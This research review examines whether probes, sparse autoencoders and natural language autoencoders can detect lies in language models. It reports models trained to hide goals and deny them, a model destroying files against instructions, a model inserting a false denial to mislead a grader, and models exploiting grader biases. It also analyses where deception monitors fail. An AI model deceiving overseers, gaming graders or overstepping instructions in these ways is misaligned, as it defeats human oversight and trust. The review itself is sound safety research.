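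Use is the hardest to test, because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goal. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a deceiver as much as an honest speaker, but the two produce different outputs. Suppose researchers shift the representation of "Mercury is larger than Venus" from false toward true. A model trying to answer correctly should become more likely to choose Mercury, and one trying to give a wrong answer should become less likely to. If the model is only copying the professor, its answer should not change. Of these results, only a shift away from Mercury would support the claim that the model lied.

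### Probes for truth

The first studies of truth probes tested one condition at a time. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), who relied on accuracy, trained probes on hidden states for true and false statements such as "Penguins can fly," and the probes classified new statements of the same kind well. None of the statements contained a negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

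Burns and colleagues (2022) relied on coherence, which requires no labels. Their probe assigns a probability p to a statement and q to its negation, and training minimizes:

loss = (p + q − 1)² + (the smaller of p and q)²

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the loss is only 0.01. If both are 0.5, the first term is zero but the second is 0.25, so the probe can't minimize the loss by assigning 0.5 to every statement. However, negating a sentence also reverses many properties other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of whether most Westerners believe the sentence. They found that this method, too, failed when they rephrased sentences with negations.

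Marks and Tegmark (2023) then looked for directions that worked across more varied sentences. The direction that separated true from false seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein regard as weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark also tested whether a model used the direction, by editing it while the model judged whether a statement was true. That is the right kind of experiment, but a model could use such a direction when asked to judge truth and not use it when arguing for a professor's answer.

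A probe for truth can also confuse what is true with what the model is about to answer, since the two coincide whenever the model is honest. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes trained only on cases where the model complied with a request for the truth had an AUC near zero on deceptive cases. That score means the probe ranked nearly every pair the wrong way around, so it doesn't show that the model had learned to hide what it knew. Probes trained on both kinds of case reached an AUC of 1.000 at the final layer, even for a model that had learned from rewards to answer falsely.

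The model therefore still encoded the truth. As with the image models that encoded blue and answered "yellow," this alone doesn't show that the model used the truth to choose a false answer.

### Probes for deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tried to detect the intention to deceive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the method:

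1. A prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person.
2. The researchers insert the same factual statement as the model's reply in both cases, for example one that begins "The blue whale is the."
3. A linear probe learns to predict from the hidden states at the reply which of the two prompts came before it. The researchers exclude the last five tokens, so that the probe can't use the truth or falsity of the completed statement.

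The probe generalized well to very different situations, such as a simulated trader concealing its use of inside information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for the probe.

These scores are impressive, but somebody else chose the model's words in the training examples, so the model told no lie of its own. The two conditions differed only in an instruction, which a probe can decode as easily as a professor's opinion. A probe that detects an instruction to deceive, or a role that calls for deception, could also score well in scenarios that supply such a role.

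Natarajan and colleagues' results fit this suspicion. They trained the same kind of probe on Gemma-2-9B and tested it on ten datasets, where its average AUC was 0.689. Its AUC was 0.984 in a game where the model was instructed to lie, but only 0.374, worse than chance, on questions where a role pressured the model to deny a fact it knew. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company. The model answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the probe classified the answer as deceptive.

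The wording of the honest and deceptive prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect intent and that different kinds of deception need different probes. The results would fit at least as well if the probes detected different kinds of instruction. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found between 20 and nearly 100 linear directions that encode deception, depending on the model. Deception may have no uniform representation, or models may store the same information many times.

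A probe with a high AUC can also miss most of the cases it is meant to detect. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports had an AUC of 0.979. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 18.9% of the falsified reports. If those rates applied to 1,000 statements of which 10 were lies, the probe would catch about two lies and raise about ten false alarms.

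In the same experiment, Gemini wrote the reports, but the probe read the hidden states of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the record of what Gemini had done. The probe's success therefore can't show that Gemini represented anything as false. Even a deception probe applied to the model that wrote the text may be detecting something that any attentive reader would notice.

### The shortage of known lies

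To test whether a detector recognizes lies, researchers need statements they already know are lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't have enough such statements, for three reasons.

Misleading behavior can be a reflex. A stick insect deceives birds without representing what they believe. Smith and colleagues apply this idea to a model that learned to summarize loan applications while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model described applicants of disfavored nationalities more critically. It may have planned to evade the monitor, or it may just have acquired a habit of describing these applicants that way.

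Second, the model may be playing a role. Gemini 2.5 Pro, cast as a secret service agent, assured the president that a facility was secure after a breach. It also described its own posture and steady voice as if it were writing fiction, and an author does not lie to the reader by writing a character who lies.

Third, a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise when a prompt told it that it was Qwen, a different model. But in the more theatrical scenarios, Gemini almost always dropped its role when a user told it to stop. A statement that contradicts what a model said elsewhere may therefore be sincere in its new context. In the planet example, the professor's opinion might have persuaded the model that Mercury is larger.

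Researchers could label a statement as a lie only when the deception is explicit in the model's chain of thought. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models, but this method would mislabel all other lies as honest. A detector trained on these labels might then recognize only explicit mentions of deception.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, encountered these problems on a large scale. They collected about 200,000 examples in which models might lie spontaneously, and about 25% of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them. They then fine-tuned Gemma models to answer whether they had lied. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types.

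One of these types is a rationalization test. Examples in the prompt teach the model that a star marks the correct option. When the star then appears next to a wrong option, the model chooses that option and defends it without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues label this a lie about how the model reached its conclusion. But they later suggest that the process writing the explanation may have no access to the star's influence, in which case the model "conceals nothing." If so, the responses they label as lies would be rationalizations, and a detector trained on those labels would have no lie to detect.

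### Identical denials

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) look for knowing falsehoods, which they define as statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intent. They accept three kinds of evidence of this belief: the context clearly states the truth, the model states the truth when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or the model went through training in which it could succeed only by learning the fact. They trained probes on falsehoods that contradict their context and tested the probes on falsehoods identified by the other two kinds of evidence.

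In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight versions of a Qwen model, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) had introduced seven of them. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each version about its own goal and about goals it did not have. A reader who sees only a denial can't tell whether it is true. The probes ranked false denials above true ones with an AUC of 0.90 or higher in five of the eight versions.

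The eighth version had learned to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud company, but to behave like the original model with free-tier users. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to business customers, with a 2% false-alarm rate. When the prompt identified the user as a free customer, the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. Both conditions used the same model and the same goal, so the probe was not merely responding to the topic or to traces of fine-tuning. This is some of the best evidence that a probe can track what a model represents about itself.

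The failures are harder to interpret. For one version, the AUC was only 0.63. It rose to 0.93 when the conversation contained an example of the hidden behavior, and Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that without the example, this model does not necessarily believe it has the goal. That may be right, since Cooney and colleagues also found evidence that models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. But then a low AUC is as much evidence that the model lacks the belief as that the probe doesn't work. Adding the example also changes the task, because the conversation then contains evidence that contradicts the model's denial.

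Another test comes close to the professor case. Researchers selected questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then gave it a hint from a supposed answer key. They appended the question "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" and compared the model's hidden states after an inserted "Yes" and an inserted "No." In Qwen models with 9 billion or more parameters, the best probes distinguished changed from unchanged answers almost perfectly, and so did the probabilities the models assigned to the two replies.

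The test shows that information about the hint's influence can be recovered afterward, but not that the model represented a false explanation as false while writing it. The models may seem to have known that the hint decided their answer, but a model could also work out the question again and notice that its own answer would be different. It could do this just as well for another model's answer. The answer key may also have changed the model's belief about the right answer, making its reply sincere. And because the researchers inserted "Yes," the model did not choose to deny the hint's influence.

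### Labelled features

Probes look for a property that researchers chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead searches for recurring patterns and leaves it to people to interpret them. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state from a few entries in a large dictionary:

rebuilt state = constant + sum over i of (activity of feature i × direction of feature i)

Training penalizes both the error in the rebuilt state and the total feature activity, so most features are inactive on any given token. Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graphs use similar features.

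A person or a language model names a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active and describing what they have in common. Suppose the top passages for one feature come from spy stories in which somebody hides a document. "Concealment" would be a reasonable label, but so would "secrets" or "fiction about spies." If the feature is also active when the model reads about somebody else's secret, its activity doesn't show that the model represents its own behavior as concealment. To support the label, researchers would have to test the feature on new cases, including ones where the model handles confidential information openly and with permission.

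Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, states that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. According to the card, interpretability analyses indicate that "it is aware that these actions are transgressive while it ..."

If a feature labelled "rule violation" were active while the model deleted files it was told to keep, that would be good evidence that the model encodes information about the violation. This encoding would not be very surprising, since the prohibition is in the prompt and the deletion is in the model's output. It is fair to call the model "aware" if that means this information was available to it, but the active feature doesn't show that the model recognized its action as wrong and took that into account.

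Suppressing the feature could help decide between these readings, but researchers would need to predict the direction of the change. If the model then broke more rules, the representation had been restraining it. If it broke fewer, the representation may have been part of how it planned the violation. If nothing changed, that would suggest the model registered the violation without using that information, unless another copy of the representation took over its role. Anthropic reports that steering against the representation of being graded affected how Mythos 5 communicated in coding tasks, but that representation is different from representing a statement as false.

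Showing that a model lied about an action requires a false report about the action and evidence that the model represented that report as false. Awareness that the action was wrong is not enough by itself, because an action is not a statement.

### Translating hidden states into text

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that produces descriptions directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model. The first, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state in place of a word and writes a short text about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this text and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Both learn to make the rebuilt state as close as possible to the original. The researchers measure success as:

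variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the states from their mean)

A reconstructor that always returned the average state would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The published versions score between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They asked Opus to describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a passage. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. When the verbalizer later writes as if it were reporting thoughts, that style may come partly from this initial training.

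### Accuracy and invented details

The researchers tested whether the texts for three Claude models contained information that a hidden state should carry, such as a user's occupation. The results generally improved with training, though sometimes only slightly. In one classification task, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that could read the original input would probably do well on all these tests, so they mainly show that training makes the texts more informative.

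The texts also often contain invented details, and the rate did not fall during training. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims were more often correct when they described general themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred at several neighboring tokens. Readers can check claims about the input against the input itself, but they can't do this for claims about the model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that these rules of thumb have been shown to work only for claims about the input.

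A description can be false even if it allows the hidden state to be reconstructed accurately. Suppose there are only two hidden states, one for texts in which two numbers conflict and one for texts in which they agree. The verbalizer writes "The assistant is lying" for the first and "The assistant is honest" for the second, and the reconstructor learns which sentence belongs to which state. The variance explained is then 1, even though nobody has lied.

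Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly. This is good evidence against a secret code in the choice of words, but a consistent misdescription would also survive translation. And if a representation of falsehood accounted for only 1% of the variance in the hidden state, the verbalizer could omit or misdescribe it with almost no effect on the score.

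The verbalizer may also add knowledge of its own. In one test, a Claude model had learned from invented documents that graders have certain biases, and had learned to exploit them secretly. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated auditor found this hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with access to the new method, compared with less than 3% without it. The method is evidently useful for finding hypotheses, but the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so some of the relevant knowledge may have come from its own parameters instead of the hidden state.

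### What the descriptions show about lying

Anthropic applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one case, a user asked for a calculation whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the calculator tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The verbalizer's text referred to deception at the token where the model gave its answer, but not at earlier tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

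An attribution graph supported the account of where the answer came from. The model had already computed 491 while reading the question, and this result outweighed the tool's. The reference to deception has less support, because the verbalizer might describe any conflict between two numbers as deception. One could check this by applying the verbalizer to responses in which the model openly reports the same discrepancy.

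A case from the testing of Claude Mythos Preview comes closer to a lie. The model used a programming technique that its instructions prohibited and added a line to its code denying that it had done so. The model's own output showed that the denial was false. The verbalizer's text described the line as a way to mislead a grader. If that description is accurate, it establishes the purpose of the false statement, which is part of claim 5 and can't be established from the code alone. To test the description, researchers could remove the supposed aim of misleading the grader from the hidden state and check whether the denial disappears.

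They ran a test of this kind in a simpler situation. In the prompt, even numbers earned a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text, rebuilt a hidden state from each version, and added the difference to the model's state at a single token. This made odd answers more common, and more so than adding a random direction did. The edited words did not name the desired answer, so this is good evidence that the model used its representation of the reward. But the behavior was fragile and apparently did not recur when the researchers used the public version of the model. A matched edit to an unrelated word would be a stricter control than a random direction.

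The method has been tested most thoroughly on a different problem, detecting when a model suspects that it is being tested but doesn't say so. Anthropic reports signs of this suspicion on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In eleven sets of test prompts, more realistic wording reduced the measured suspicion or left it unchanged, as one would expect if the method detects something real. The researchers counted a transcript if the text for any one of 50 sampled tokens indicated suspicion, so the percentages are not probabilities that the model believed it was being tested. An independent error rate of 0.1% per token would be enough to flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake. An unmentioned suspicion is an omission, and becomes part of a lie only if the model goes on to deny it.

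Anthropic's researchers read the descriptions for general themes rather than single claims, and try to confirm a finding with independent methods before they fully trust it. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens about every hidden state. According to Anthropic, this makes it impractical to cover every token of a long transcript or to monitor a model on a large scale during training.
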